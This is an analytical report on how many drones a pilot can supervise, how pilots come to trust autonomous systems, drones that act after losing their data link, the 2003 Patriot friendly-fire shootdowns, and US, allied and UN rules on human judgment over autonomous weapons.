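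The pilots' mistakes are more informative than those fractions of a second. A pilot who had lost track of a drone often looked first at a different one, especially one he had just used. If he gave an order based on that first glance, he could send the wrong aircraft.

*FleetScape* (2026) seems to suggest the opposite. Its participants used a three-dimensional display to supervise 5, 10 and 15 drones inspecting buildings. Researchers froze the simulation at intervals and asked them what was happening. Average scores for perceiving the mission's progress rose from 0.65 with 5 drones to 0.80 with 15. The result shows that a good display can help someone follow a large fleet on a routine job. It isn't evidence that a fighter pilot could direct 15 drones, because inspecting buildings is more predictable than fighting and the participants weren't also flying an aircraft.

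The experiment that most closely matches a fighter cockpit comes from the training company CAE. In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) had 14 military pilots and 14 people with little or no flying experience fly an F-16 simulator while directing four CCAs from a tablet. On each of four missions, participants had to judge whether each of five objects was a real air-defence target or a decoy. In two of the missions, they also had to steer around some fishing boats that turned hostile.

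In one mission, people who reported a higher workload followed the software's recommendations less often and identified the objects less accurately. The other three missions showed no such relationship, and the researchers suspect this was because the boats didn't add enough work. Every participant had four drones, so the experiment can't show whether two would have been easier to direct or whether anyone could have directed six.

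### What pilots have done in flight

In published flight tests, each pilot has directed one to three drones. In 2022 the US Navy flew four tests in which an F/A-18 commanded three drones, with the pilots entering commands on a tablet, according to NAVAIR's *F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

In July 2025 the Air Force announced that the pilots of an F-16C and an F-15E had each controlled two XQ-58A Valkyries over Florida in an air combat training scenario. The Valkyrie, made by the US company Kratos, is an older experimental drone that first flew in 2019 (Air & Space Forces Magazine). In *Air Force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms*, Hodges (2025), writing for the Air Force's research laboratory, says the flight reduced pilot workload and improved situational awareness. She gives no measurements and does not say what the flight was compared with. Controlling two of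 these drones may well be less work than steering two drones by hand, but it is presumably more work than flying without any. The F-15E has a second seat for a weapons officer, and the announcement does not mention whether that officer helped.

Navy F-35 pilots have used tablets to direct several drones called collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) at once, but only in a simulator. Fletcher (2026) reports in *Navy F-35 pilots train to wield drones with touchscreen tablets* that the pilots and drones fought together and struck targets, but gives no figures for workload or mistakes.

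Using a tablet to direct drones may be part of the problem. A General Atomics vice president has admitted that managing a tablet while flying a jet and operating its weapons is really hard, according to SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots*. In a February 2026 test, an F-22 pilot directed the company's MQ-20 through software running on the fighter. A better interface shortens interaction time, but it doesn't help a pilot who hasn't noticed that a drone is in trouble.

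On 1 December 2026 Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, told a conference that a "massive cognitive load" was already overwhelming operators in general. Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, reports that Cropsey wants CCA drones to be as intuitive as a phone, which is complex inside but simple to use. Unlike most phone users, however, a pilot who authorises a shot may need to know why the machine did what it did, such as why it labelled an aircraft as hostile.

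### Three ways to raise the number

Air forces can try to shorten interaction time, lengthen neglect time or give part of the job to someone else. Each method changes what the pilot knows or decides. The figures below start from the pilot in the invented example, who is flying his own aircraft and has a fan-out of 2.3.

A play is a named routine that pilots and planners work out and rehearse before the flight, as an American football team does. A play called "Gate" might send one drone to each side of the fighter, 40 kilometres ahead, with their radars off until the pilot turns for home. The pilot only has to name the play and mark the place. If that cuts interaction time from 30 seconds to 10, fan-out, the number of drones one pilot can direct, rises to 3.4.

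The pilot gives up authority over the details because people on the ground settled them earlier, and he may forget some of them. If an airliner strays into the area, he has to remember what each drone will do next and decide whether to cancel the whole play or change one part of it, at the moment when he has the least time.

Andrews (2020), in *Human Performance Modeling*, studied a pilot who can tell a drone which direction to fly, direct an engagement or leave more of the tactics to battle-management software. The thesis concludes that a pilot combining these methods could command up to three drones, as well as his own aircraft, against four opponents with an acceptable workload. This result comes from a computer model, though, and the modeled workload peaked during heavy communication, which a real air battle could easily make worse.

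If drones can coordinate among themselves, the pilot can give one instruction to a group and let its software decide which drone searches, which jams and which stays back. If they also cover for one another when something goes wrong, each can go longer without his attention. Doubling this neglect time to 120 seconds would raise fan-out, the number of drones he can direct, to 3.7. If a whole group needed no more attention than a single drone, the gain could be much larger, because he could direct six drones in two groups of three.

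In exchange, the pilot no longer assigns the individual jobs and may not know which drone is doing what. This matters most when a drone requests permission to fire, because he has to work out how it got there and what its sensors have detected. A false track is also more dangerous in a group. If the drones share it, they may all move towards the same airliner, and the pilot could mistake their agreement for confirmation.

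**A second person**, such as a weapons officer in the back seat or a controller on the ground or in a larger aircraft, can direct the drones without having to fly. In the example, interaction time returns to 15 seconds and fan-out to 3. This option brings the smallest gain of the three, but it depends least on software that nobody has yet proved in combat.

Having a separate controller direct the drones divides authority. The pilot may see a threat that the controller can't, and the controller may move a drone that the pilot was counting on. They have to keep telling each other what they are doing, which takes time from both. A back-seat officer at least shares the pilot's aircraft and hears the same warnings, while a ground controller depends on data links.

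### Measuring whether pilots trust their drones

Trust affects fan-out because it affects how long a pilot will leave a drone alone. Olsen and Goodrich found that users often stepped in before a robot reported a problem, and noted that people who distrust a robot step in much sooner. If the pilot in the example checks a drone every 30 seconds although it can fly unattended for 60, his fan-out falls from 2.3 to 1.7, and he would be better off with one drone than with two.

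Scielzo and Lin studied pilots' trust by asking them about it and watching what they did. While flying, participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 on the tablet, and the box blinked if they hadn't entered a score for 45 seconds. They also filled in a questionnaire after each mission. The researchers recorded how often participants followed the software's recommendations and how accurately they told targets from decoys.

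The scores given in flight depended heavily on the software's early recommendations, averaging 3.8 in the two missions where these were right and 2.4 in the two where they were wrong. Software that started well but got its last two recommendations wrong earned about as much trust as software that was right throughout, which is worrying if a drone's sensors fail halfway through a flight.

But the in-flight scores did not correlate significantly with how often a person followed the recommendations or how accurate that person was. The questionnaire scores correlated moderately with both (0.48 and 0.41). (In the paper's discussion, both measures are described as related to performance, which does not match the results for the in-flight score.) The questionnaire may have done better partly because of hindsight, since participants were told after each decision whether they had been right and so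 knew by the end of a mission how well it had gone.

Pilots' stated trust in the software can differ from how much they rely on it. A pilot who rates his trust as low may still follow the software because a missile is coming and he has no time to check, while one who rates it as high may still look at each drone's sensor data because his orders require it. Under the rules of the CAE experiment, participants had to treat any confidence score above 80% as a recommendation to attack, so they may sometimes have complied because of the rules rather than because they trusted the software.

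Physical signals can help assess pilots' trust without asking them, but they are hard to interpret. Scielzo and Lin found slightly different heart-rate changes around the moments when pilots learned whether they had been right. Surprise or effort could explain the differences as easily as a change in trust, and the simulator's metal shell blocked much of the data from the wristbands. They also report that DARPA's air combat programme tracked pilots' eyes and their use of the controls to assess trust.

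Pilots who lost trust in all their drones after one made a mistake would have to supervise every drone closely. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* describes an experiment in which 13 experienced fighter pilots flew six simulated scenarios, four of them with one unreliable drone. Its errors did not significantly lower the pilots' trust in the other drones. This is encouraging, but with only 13 pilots, the study could have missed a modest effect.

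An air force could measure reliance more directly by recording when a pilot checks each drone and when that drone needs help. Suppose the drone can manage alone for 60 seconds. A pilot who checks it every 30 seconds is using attention that he could give to another aircraft. One who checks it every two minutes, perhaps out of automation bias, may leave it in trouble for a minute each time.

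## Who decides when the link fails or time runs out

A pilot can check a drone only while the data link works, and a capable enemy will jam that link. Planners therefore have to decide beforehand what the drone will do without instructions. It can return, wait, carry on with a non-lethal task, or complete an attack that a person has already authorised. The US Air Force still has to test how its CCAs perform when communications are jammed or interrupted, according to Tom's Hardware's *F-22 Raptor pilot successfully demonstrates command of 'wingman' fighter drone*.

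| If the link fails | When a person decided | What may have changed since |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | Before take-off, when planners chose the way home | The enemy has moved an air-defence battery under the route, or the base is under attack. |
| Circle and wait | Before take-off, when planners chose the place and the fuel limit | The pilot has left the area, or the enemy has found the drone. |
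| Continue a non-lethal task, such as a search | When the pilot assigned the task, perhaps an hour ago | A ceasefire has begun, or foreign aircraft have arrived and may take the drone for an attacker. |
| Complete an authorised attack | When the operator approved the target | The target has surrendered, driven into a village or turned out to be friendly. |

Returning is less cautious than it looks, because if every drone turns back when its link fails, the enemy can force them all back by jamming. A returning drone also has to get past its own side's air defences, perhaps without a working identification signal. Waiting preserves the pilot's choices only while the fuel lasts.

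Completing an attack is the only one of these instructions meant to kill, but the decision behind it may also be the most recent. If a small drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour loses its link 300 metres from a tank, it reaches the tank about 11 seconds later. But if a drone flies 200 kilometres without a link at 150 kilometres an hour, the decision to attack is 80 minutes old when the drone arrives.

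### What Ukrainian drones do after losing contact

Many Ukrainian drones can complete an attack alone, using what their operators call target lock. The operator picks and marks a target in the drone's video. Software then follows the target from frame to frame and steers the drone towards it, even if the link drops. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator and now an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment, described this to Business Insider, whose report the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN relayed in August 2026. Links can drop even without jamming. The Hornet, a medium-range drone, communicates through a Starlink satellite terminal and can lose the satellite in a steep dive.

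The Kyiv Independent compares target lock to the focus tracking in a digital camera. According to Trench Art, target lock spread in 2025 to short-range FPV drones, which operators fly through a live video feed, and in 2026 to longer-range fixed-wing drones. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that makes guidance modules, says that one brigade's hit rate rose from 20% to 80%, which would cut the drones needed for each hit from 5 to 1.25. This figure is preliminary and comes from the seller, and easier targets or better pilots could explain part of the rise.

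Under the US definitions, a drone with target lock is semi-autonomous, because a person selected the target. Software that only follows an object won't break off an attack on a vehicle if the soldiers beside it raise their hands. It might also switch to another vehicle that passes in front of the target.

It is harder to establish how often drones select targets themselves. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* concludes that Ukrainian systems typically don't find, select and engage targets independently. Zhluktenko also says that systems now in the field largely keep a person in the loop. But software is increasingly the first to suggest a target. In October 2026 Radio Svoboda quoted a speaker who was delighted that AI can draw a box around a target a kilometre away before the operator has seen it. An operator who accepts that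 box is much like an officer with an AI adviser, but has less time.

Some drones may continue an attack after losing contact with their operator. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* says that an operator can guide a drone to the target's area and, if contact then fails, the drone can search for the target itself. Ukraine says that in the June 2025 attack on Russian air bases, some drones lost their signal, continued along planned routes and armed their warheads automatically when they detected their targets. People had chosen the bases and the kind of target beforehand, and parked bombers are among the easiest military targets to tell from civilian objects.

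Ten Ukrainian drones reportedly cut their own links near Chasiv Yar in mid-2024, then found and killed Russian soldiers. The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, and Kyiv has not confirmed it, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). Officially, Ukraine fields no systems that select and engage targets without human involvement, and it prohibits AI in the final stage of interception. But its defence ministry advertises automatic terminal guidance, which that prohibition would rule out if taken literally, so the prohibition presumably covers choosing the target and not steering towards it.

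The evidence is better for a Russian drone that killed three civilians near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Ukrainian investigators believe its operators sent it to the general area, where it selected a target itself, most likely propane tanks. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reports that drones recovered in the region carried Nvidia minicomputers and lacked communication antennas. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that the object-recognition code in the wreckage was unencrypted and still readable.

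Without an antenna, nobody could have approved the final dive. Someone could still have loaded a picture or the position of the tanks before launch. The investigators belong to the side under attack, but their account is stronger evidence than a developer's anecdote because other experts could examine the hardware and code.

### A budget of 50 seconds

A jammed drone acts alone because no message can reach it. In air defence, a person may have too little time to decide even when the link works.

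Suppose a radar detects a missile 40 kilometres away, flying towards a ship at 800 metres a second. It will arrive in 50 seconds. The system needs 10 of those to establish a track, 2 to pass data over the link and 20 for the interceptor's flight. That leaves 18 seconds for a decision. If three missiles arrive together and an officer considers them one by one, she has 6 seconds for each. These numbers are invented, but the sum is the same for any missile:

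decision time = distance / speed − (tracking + link + interceptor flight)

Every kilometre by which detection comes later costs 1.25 seconds:

| Distance at detection | Time to impact | Left for a decision | Each of three missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km | 50 s | 18 s | 6 s |
| 30 km | 37.5 s | 5.5 s | 1.8 s |
| 25 km | 31 s | None | None |

The officer has 18 seconds only if the interceptor can meet the missile at the ship's side. To stop the missile 4 kilometres out, she has to decide 5 seconds sooner. The 18 seconds also leave no time for a second shot if the interceptor misses. She could approve all three engagements at once and use the whole 18 seconds, but then she might not notice that one of the tracks is a friendly aircraft.

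### Automatic defence with a person watching

Armed forces handle such attacks with weapons that can fire automatically under supervision. The crews of US cruisers and destroyers can choose how automated their Aegis combat system is. At the lower levels, someone has to act before the ship fires a missile. At the highest, called Auto-Special, Aegis fires at any track that meets criteria the crew entered beforehand, unless a person stops it. The captain makes the main decisions when she approves the criteria and orders the crew to switch on Auto-Special.

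Keeping people in charge of each shot doesn't prevent mistakes either. The captain of the Vincennes, an Aegis ship, made the decision to fire on the airliner himself. In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, the USS Gettysburg, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes a crew under added stress from Houthi drones and anti-ship missiles that had come earlier than the crew expected.

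Patriot, the US Army's ground-based air defence system, has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly. Hawley writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence an engagement.

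In the first days of the 1991 Gulf War, computers controlled Patriot's fire without soldiers taking part in the decision, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*. Stray signals from radars and jammers produced false targets, and units later switched to manual engagement. Despite this early warning, Hawley recalls, the Army came out of the war too confident in automatic operation.

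### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol heading straight at them on their radar. It was the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. Patriot sent the aircraft an electronic identification query and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both airmen, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

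US Central Command found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules. It attributed the misidentification to a failure in the Tornado's transponder (American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004)). The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry agreed that the transponder was faulty but listed eight contributory factors, five of them on Patriot's side.

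Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world, not just the threat from Iraq, and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. Nobody had loaded one set of identification codes that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working alone, not that a computer was in charge. Patriot crews also trained to engage early and trust the system. The board thought that if this crew had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the system would probably have stopped classifying it as a missile.

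The British summary says the crew launched the missile but doesn't specify which mode Patriot was in. More generally, the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, described Patriot's operating protocol in that war as largely automatic.

Commanders then wanted a second look before any launch. According to Hawley, they left Patriot in automatic mode but had crews put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because Patriot was still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18. Its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

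In Central Command's summary, by contrast, two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, each report made the others more confident, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles (The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004)). Hawley's account may explain the difference, because an order to ready the launchers was in effect an order to fire, whatever the officer meant. If interference affected both batteries, the second report was also much weaker confirmation than it seemed. The public accounts give the crew's decision time only for the Tornado.

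Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of the war, while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles. If the system had mislabelled one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been false. Crews who had learned to trust the software had little reason to expect such a high proportion of false alarms.

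After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says that this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, since ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for crews to ask permission. Luckily, no more missiles came. The Army later added satellite radios at battalion level and software to identify aircraft better (U.S. Army, *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom*, 2004). Crews began to train on similar incidents and learned to question the system's labels. But in 2017 Hawley still considered their training too short, and he reported that similar mistakes recurred in tests when events departed from the script.

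### The chocolate factory

The Defense Science Board's remedy was more operator involvement, but Hill and Gerras, two professors at the US Army War College, think this could make things worse in a faster war. Their essay *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory* takes its title from an episode of the television comedy *I Love Lucy* in which two women wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt that keeps speeding up. They start hiding the ones they miss in their mouths and clothes. The supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and orders the belt to go faster.

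Hill and Gerras argue that the usual case for teaming, that people and machines have complementary strengths, fails when people can't keep pace. Suppose a recommendation arrives every 5 seconds and an officer needs 6 seconds to deal with each. After ten minutes, she has dealt with 100 and 20 are waiting. A new one will wait two minutes for her attention, and the battle will have changed by then.

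An overloaded operator can ask for help, but everyone else is busy too. Giving up goes against military culture, so Hill and Gerras expect her to improvise. She may approve many recommendations at once, or accept each without checking. She may also change the settings without permission, such as by displaying less information or letting the software handle more cases alone. Her superiors will still believe that a human is in the loop, while the system behaves in ways its designers never tested. Hill and Gerras conclude that AI systems able to make lethal decisions without people are probably inevitable.

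The essay makes its argument without experimental evidence, and Lavender is a poor example of the problem because the officers who reportedly spent 20 seconds on each name weren't facing incoming missiles. The standby launchers of 2003 are better evidence. To regain control, commanders changed how people and software shared the work, and the change helped cause an accidental launch.

But the Patriot crews faced only nine enemy missiles in 30 days, not a constant stream. They lacked good information, and the same software running without people would have had no better information. The argument is much stronger for a mass missile attack. Even Hawley accepts that operators could be overwhelmed in one and that too much intervention would do harm.

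### Setting the limits beforehand

If nobody has time to approve each shot, a commander can still decide what the machine may fire at, where and for how long. Jason DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, argues that human control should be judged over the whole process, including its early stages, rather than by a person's position in a loop. His example in *The End of the Loop* (2026) is a pilot who calls a play for CCAs and may be in or out of the loop, depending on where one draws it. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, considers a person who gives only the initial order to be out of the loop.

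Suppose a captain switches on automatic fire for 20 minutes against objects within 40 kilometres that are flying towards her ship at more than 600 metres a second, excluding a corridor for returning aircraft. An airliner flies at about 250 metres a second, so it can't meet the criteria unless the radar measures its speed wrongly. A cruise missile flying that slowly can't meet them either, but by the earlier calculation a person would have 128 seconds to decide whether to fire at it. The machine acts alone only when a person would have almost no time to decide, and people decide the ambiguous cases.

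The 2003 inquiries support limits of this kind. The RAF board wanted much tighter criteria based on Iraq's actual weapons, and the Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors. Either might have saved the Tornado, but they would have protected the F/A-18 less reliably, because the false track looked like a ballistic missile and the interceptor found the jet only after launch.

Limits on time matter most where civilians may appear. Suppose a drone has permission to attack military trucks on a stretch of road, and civilian trucks enter that stretch at random, once every two hours on average. The chance that at least one enters is about 4% during a five-minute permission and 39% during an hour-long one. Doubling the length of road would roughly double the rate at which civilian trucks enter. A commander who keeps the permission short and the area small can rely on what she knew when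 she gave it.

These limits move judgment earlier, so no one looks at the particular truck or sees that its driver has surrendered. The loss is small for a fast missile over open sea, because a few more seconds of human attention would rarely reveal a reason not to fire. It is large for people and vehicles on land, where such reasons are common and visible only at the last moment. A drone that completes a locked attack 11 seconds after losing contact is still carrying out a decision about one target, while one that searches a town for fuel tanks is applying a decision about a category, made before anyone saw who was standing beside the tanks.

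Making a decision earlier can also change who makes it. The people who programmed Patriot's broad missile criteria effectively decided what would count as a threat in Kuwait, without knowing which aircraft would be landing there. A commander on the spot can do better if she sets the limits herself instead of inheriting a default. Hill and Gerras's overloaded officer would be tempted to widen those limits during an attack. The software could require a second officer's consent to any change and let each permission expire unless the commander renews it.

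## Rules on human judgment and who answers for mistakes

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, requires the armed services to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". US policy allows a captain to exercise that judgment before the first shot, for example by switching on automatic fire against fast objects near her ship.

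The Pentagon deliberately chose a flexible word, "appropriate", for the level of human judgment it requires. That level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon, according to a 2018 US government paper quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Human judgment here means that people decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon. It doesn't require manual control, so a commander can meet the standard without seeing any of the individual shots.

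A general rule requiring a person to approve each shot would forbid Patriot's automatic mode and the Auto-Special setting on Aegis ships, which exist for attacks that leave only seconds to decide. It would also rule out weapons that the United States may want later. The Congressional Research Service notes that, contrary to many news reports, US policy doesn't prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, and officials have said that the country may have to develop them if competitors do.

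The rest of the directive makes the standard more specific, mainly through testing and training. The Department of Defense requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. A weapon's controls must show trained operators which actions are theirs and which are the machine's, and how to switch functions on and off. Lawyers must review each weapon, and anyone who authorises or operates one must do so with appropriate care and within the law of war. The services must reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while accomplishing the mission, but the directive doesn't give a number for those levels.

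Testers must also check that later software changes haven't weakened a weapon's critical safety features. This could be hard if the Air Force changes a drone's software overnight, as Shield AI hopes it will, because the tests would have to finish by morning.

### Which weapons skip senior review

Most new autonomous weapons need two rounds of approval on top of the usual tests. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the under secretary for policy, and the under secretary for research and engineering must all approve the weapon before formal development. A second round takes place before the weapon enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. Among other things, the officials verify that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets.

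Four groups are exempt from these approvals, though not from ordinary testing and legal review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed vehicles, ships or occupied bases from sudden or massed attacks, if they select only objects and not people as targets;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against objects;
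- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

A weapon's intended use decides whether it is exempt from review, so the same CCA drone could be exempt in one use and not in another. If it attacks only aircraft that the pilot has selected, it is exempt. If it shoots down missiles heading for the pilot's own fighter and the pilot can still stop it, it is arguably exempt because it is defending a crewed aircraft. If it has permission to attack any fighter over a strait for five minutes, it would need both rounds of approval. Commanders in the field must get that approval before moving a weapon from an exempt use to one that needs review.

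The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". Congress now requires notice of every waiver and, until the end of 2029, annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. But DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the department as largely unforthcoming about how it applies the directive to specific weapons, so the public can't tell how many have passed the review, failed it or avoided it.

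### Advisers fall outside the directive

The directive excludes AI systems that are not weapon systems, so an AI adviser that recommends targets can fall outside it. The Pentagon's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes software that points out potential targets to an operator and ranks the ones the operator has selected. The directive's tests apply to such software on an armed drone, but probably not to nearly identical software on a headquarters server that sends its list to a rocket battery.

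The strike on the school in Minab shows why the boundary matters. The UN mission found that US forces aimed the missiles at the building, so the missiles seem to have worked as designed. Testing them more thoroughly would not have revealed an outdated label in a database.

The law of war covers every strike, including those suggested by an AI adviser. The Pentagon's 2020 AI principles also require people to remain responsible for the department's AI and to understand it well enough. But the principles don't establish a review procedure for advisers comparable to the one for autonomous weapons. Just Security calls on the Pentagon to clarify where AI agents that plan and carry out several steps would fall under its rules, since such an agent may influence an attack without being part of any weapon.

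Targeting doctrine is a more natural place for rules on advisers, because it covers the whole process of choosing what to attack. Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that the revised US doctrine envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says the speed of future war may require US forces to adopt "completely autonomous systems". The doctrine warns against over-reliance on AI and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply them.

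An appendix to a document the Pentagon hasn't released keeps commanders responsible for the "priorities, effects, and timing" of attacks in their area and for obeying the law of war, whichever automated tool they use. That makes it fairly clear whom to question after a mistake. Bloomberg's account mentions no minimum time for checking a recommendation, but few outsiders can see whether the document sets one.

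### The revision due in September 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), on the use of AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies. It required Hegseth to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). The deadline was 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, though it could have finished one privately, as it did with the targeting doctrine. By law it must tell the defence committees in Congress about any change within 30 days.

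NSPM-11 orders agencies to remove barriers to AI but also to use AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Either aim could guide the revision, which could add testing to improve reliability or cut approvals to increase speed.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) feared that the revision would put speed ahead of safeguards. In a letter to Hegseth on 12 June, he argued that weaker safeguards would risk friendly fire and civilian deaths, after which allies might close their bases or airspace to US forces. An enemy could trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident. This is a good reason to test weapons against deception, and the 2003 Patriot shootdowns show that friendly fire is a real risk. But Gallego was objecting to a text that nobody outside the government had seen, so his letter can't show that the revision would remove any particular safeguard. Two of his six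 questions cover AI decision support systems as well as weapons, so answering them would go beyond the directive's present scope.

Congress has also considered putting the standard into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a draft of the annual defence authorisation bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The draft would:

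- require "appropriate levels of human judgment" and "ultimate human responsibility" by statute;
- require supervision by operators, a way to stop the system and a fail-safe return to manual control;
- require records of the data and logic behind target selection;
- create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses;
- forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

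The draft also urges the Pentagon to make the most of these technologies. The June version of the House bill left more to the Pentagon, and Liang was uncertain whether the Senate provisions would get through Congress. Even if they did, they would be hard to enforce with fewer testers, and the Pentagon office that the Senate committee wants to oversee the tests faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

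### What the GAO found in ten projects

In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a review of ten Pentagon AI projects. They included tools that identify targets, process surveillance and support tactical decisions, so the review is a rare look at software that the weapons directive may not cover. The projects were supposed to follow six "responsible AI" tenets from a 2021 memo, on matters such as oversight, verification and monitoring.

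The GAO surveyed one official from each project. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* gives the main results:

| Answer | Officials out of 10 |
|---|---|
| The team had identified risks in using the project in operations | 6 |
| The project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets | 4 |
| The official did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment | 3 |

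The first result is the least worrying, because a careful team should find risks. The four projects that found no risks, or whose officials didn't report any, may deserve more attention. The answers about alignment and monitoring are harder to excuse, although some projects were at an early stage and most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. Ten projects out of more than 300 can't show how common these problems are.

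The review found a clearer weakness in staffing. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, which helps teach the guidelines, received authority to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026. The GAO recommended that the Pentagon address the shortage and define the responsibilities of the office that oversees AI regulation. The Pentagon agreed but had done neither by 22 October. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets come from a memo and are not binding instructions.

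### British, NATO and Australian wordings

An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion website, describes an officer who has 90 seconds to approve a strike on a target that an ally's software has recommended with a confidence of 0.94. The officer has never met the analysts who built the file, and the legal adviser has 30 seconds to give an opinion. The officer asks whether they are operating to the ally's standard or their own.

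The table applies several standards to this case and to a pilot who gives a drone five minutes to attack any enemy fighter over a strait. None of them specifies a number of seconds, so the entries are interpretations.

| Standard | Officer with 90 seconds | Drone with five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| US: "appropriate levels of human judgment" | The directive doesn't cover the software. The law of war and the rules of engagement still bind the officer. | Allowed after senior review. |
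| British: "appropriate human oversight" and "context-appropriate human involvement" | The oversight standard covers AI generally, so someone has to judge whether 90 seconds is enough. | Allowed if the limits on time, area and targets count as enough involvement. |
| NATO: "appropriate levels of judgment and care", with clear human responsibility | The allies should settle in advance who answers for the recommendation and who for the strike. | The pilot or a commander must clearly be responsible for the attacks. |
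| Australian: lawfulness, values-based principles and proportionate controls | The officer gets principles but no published procedure. The software may need a legal review. | The drone needs a legal review before use, but the policy sets no fixed level of control. |
| "Meaningful human control", which 42 states support | Probably no change, because the proposal concerns autonomous weapons. | The pilot would have to know enough about the strait to foresee what the drone might attack. |

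The scope of each text matters more than its choice of adjective. Directive 3000.09 does not cover the officer's software, but British and NATO policies do, because they apply to military AI in general. Even under those policies, the word "appropriate" leaves the officer's superiors to decide whether 90 seconds is acceptable.

Australia's 2026 policy commits the country to legal reviews of new weapons and methods of warfare. Lawyers disagree about whether an AI adviser needs a new review each time its maker updates the model. According to The Cove, Australian commanders in practice work to whatever standard their coalition partner has built into the tool.

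The article proposes procedures that units could try now. One would require a second authority to approve AI-recommended strikes above a set level of risk. Another gives the legal adviser five questions to ask, starting with whether the staff can identify the target as lawful without relying on the AI. In 30 seconds, the adviser would have six seconds for each question and its answer, so the procedure would help only if the staff had settled most of the answers before the recommendation arrived.

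### Two more years of UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Their review conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November 2026, gave a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The conference did not produce a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity.

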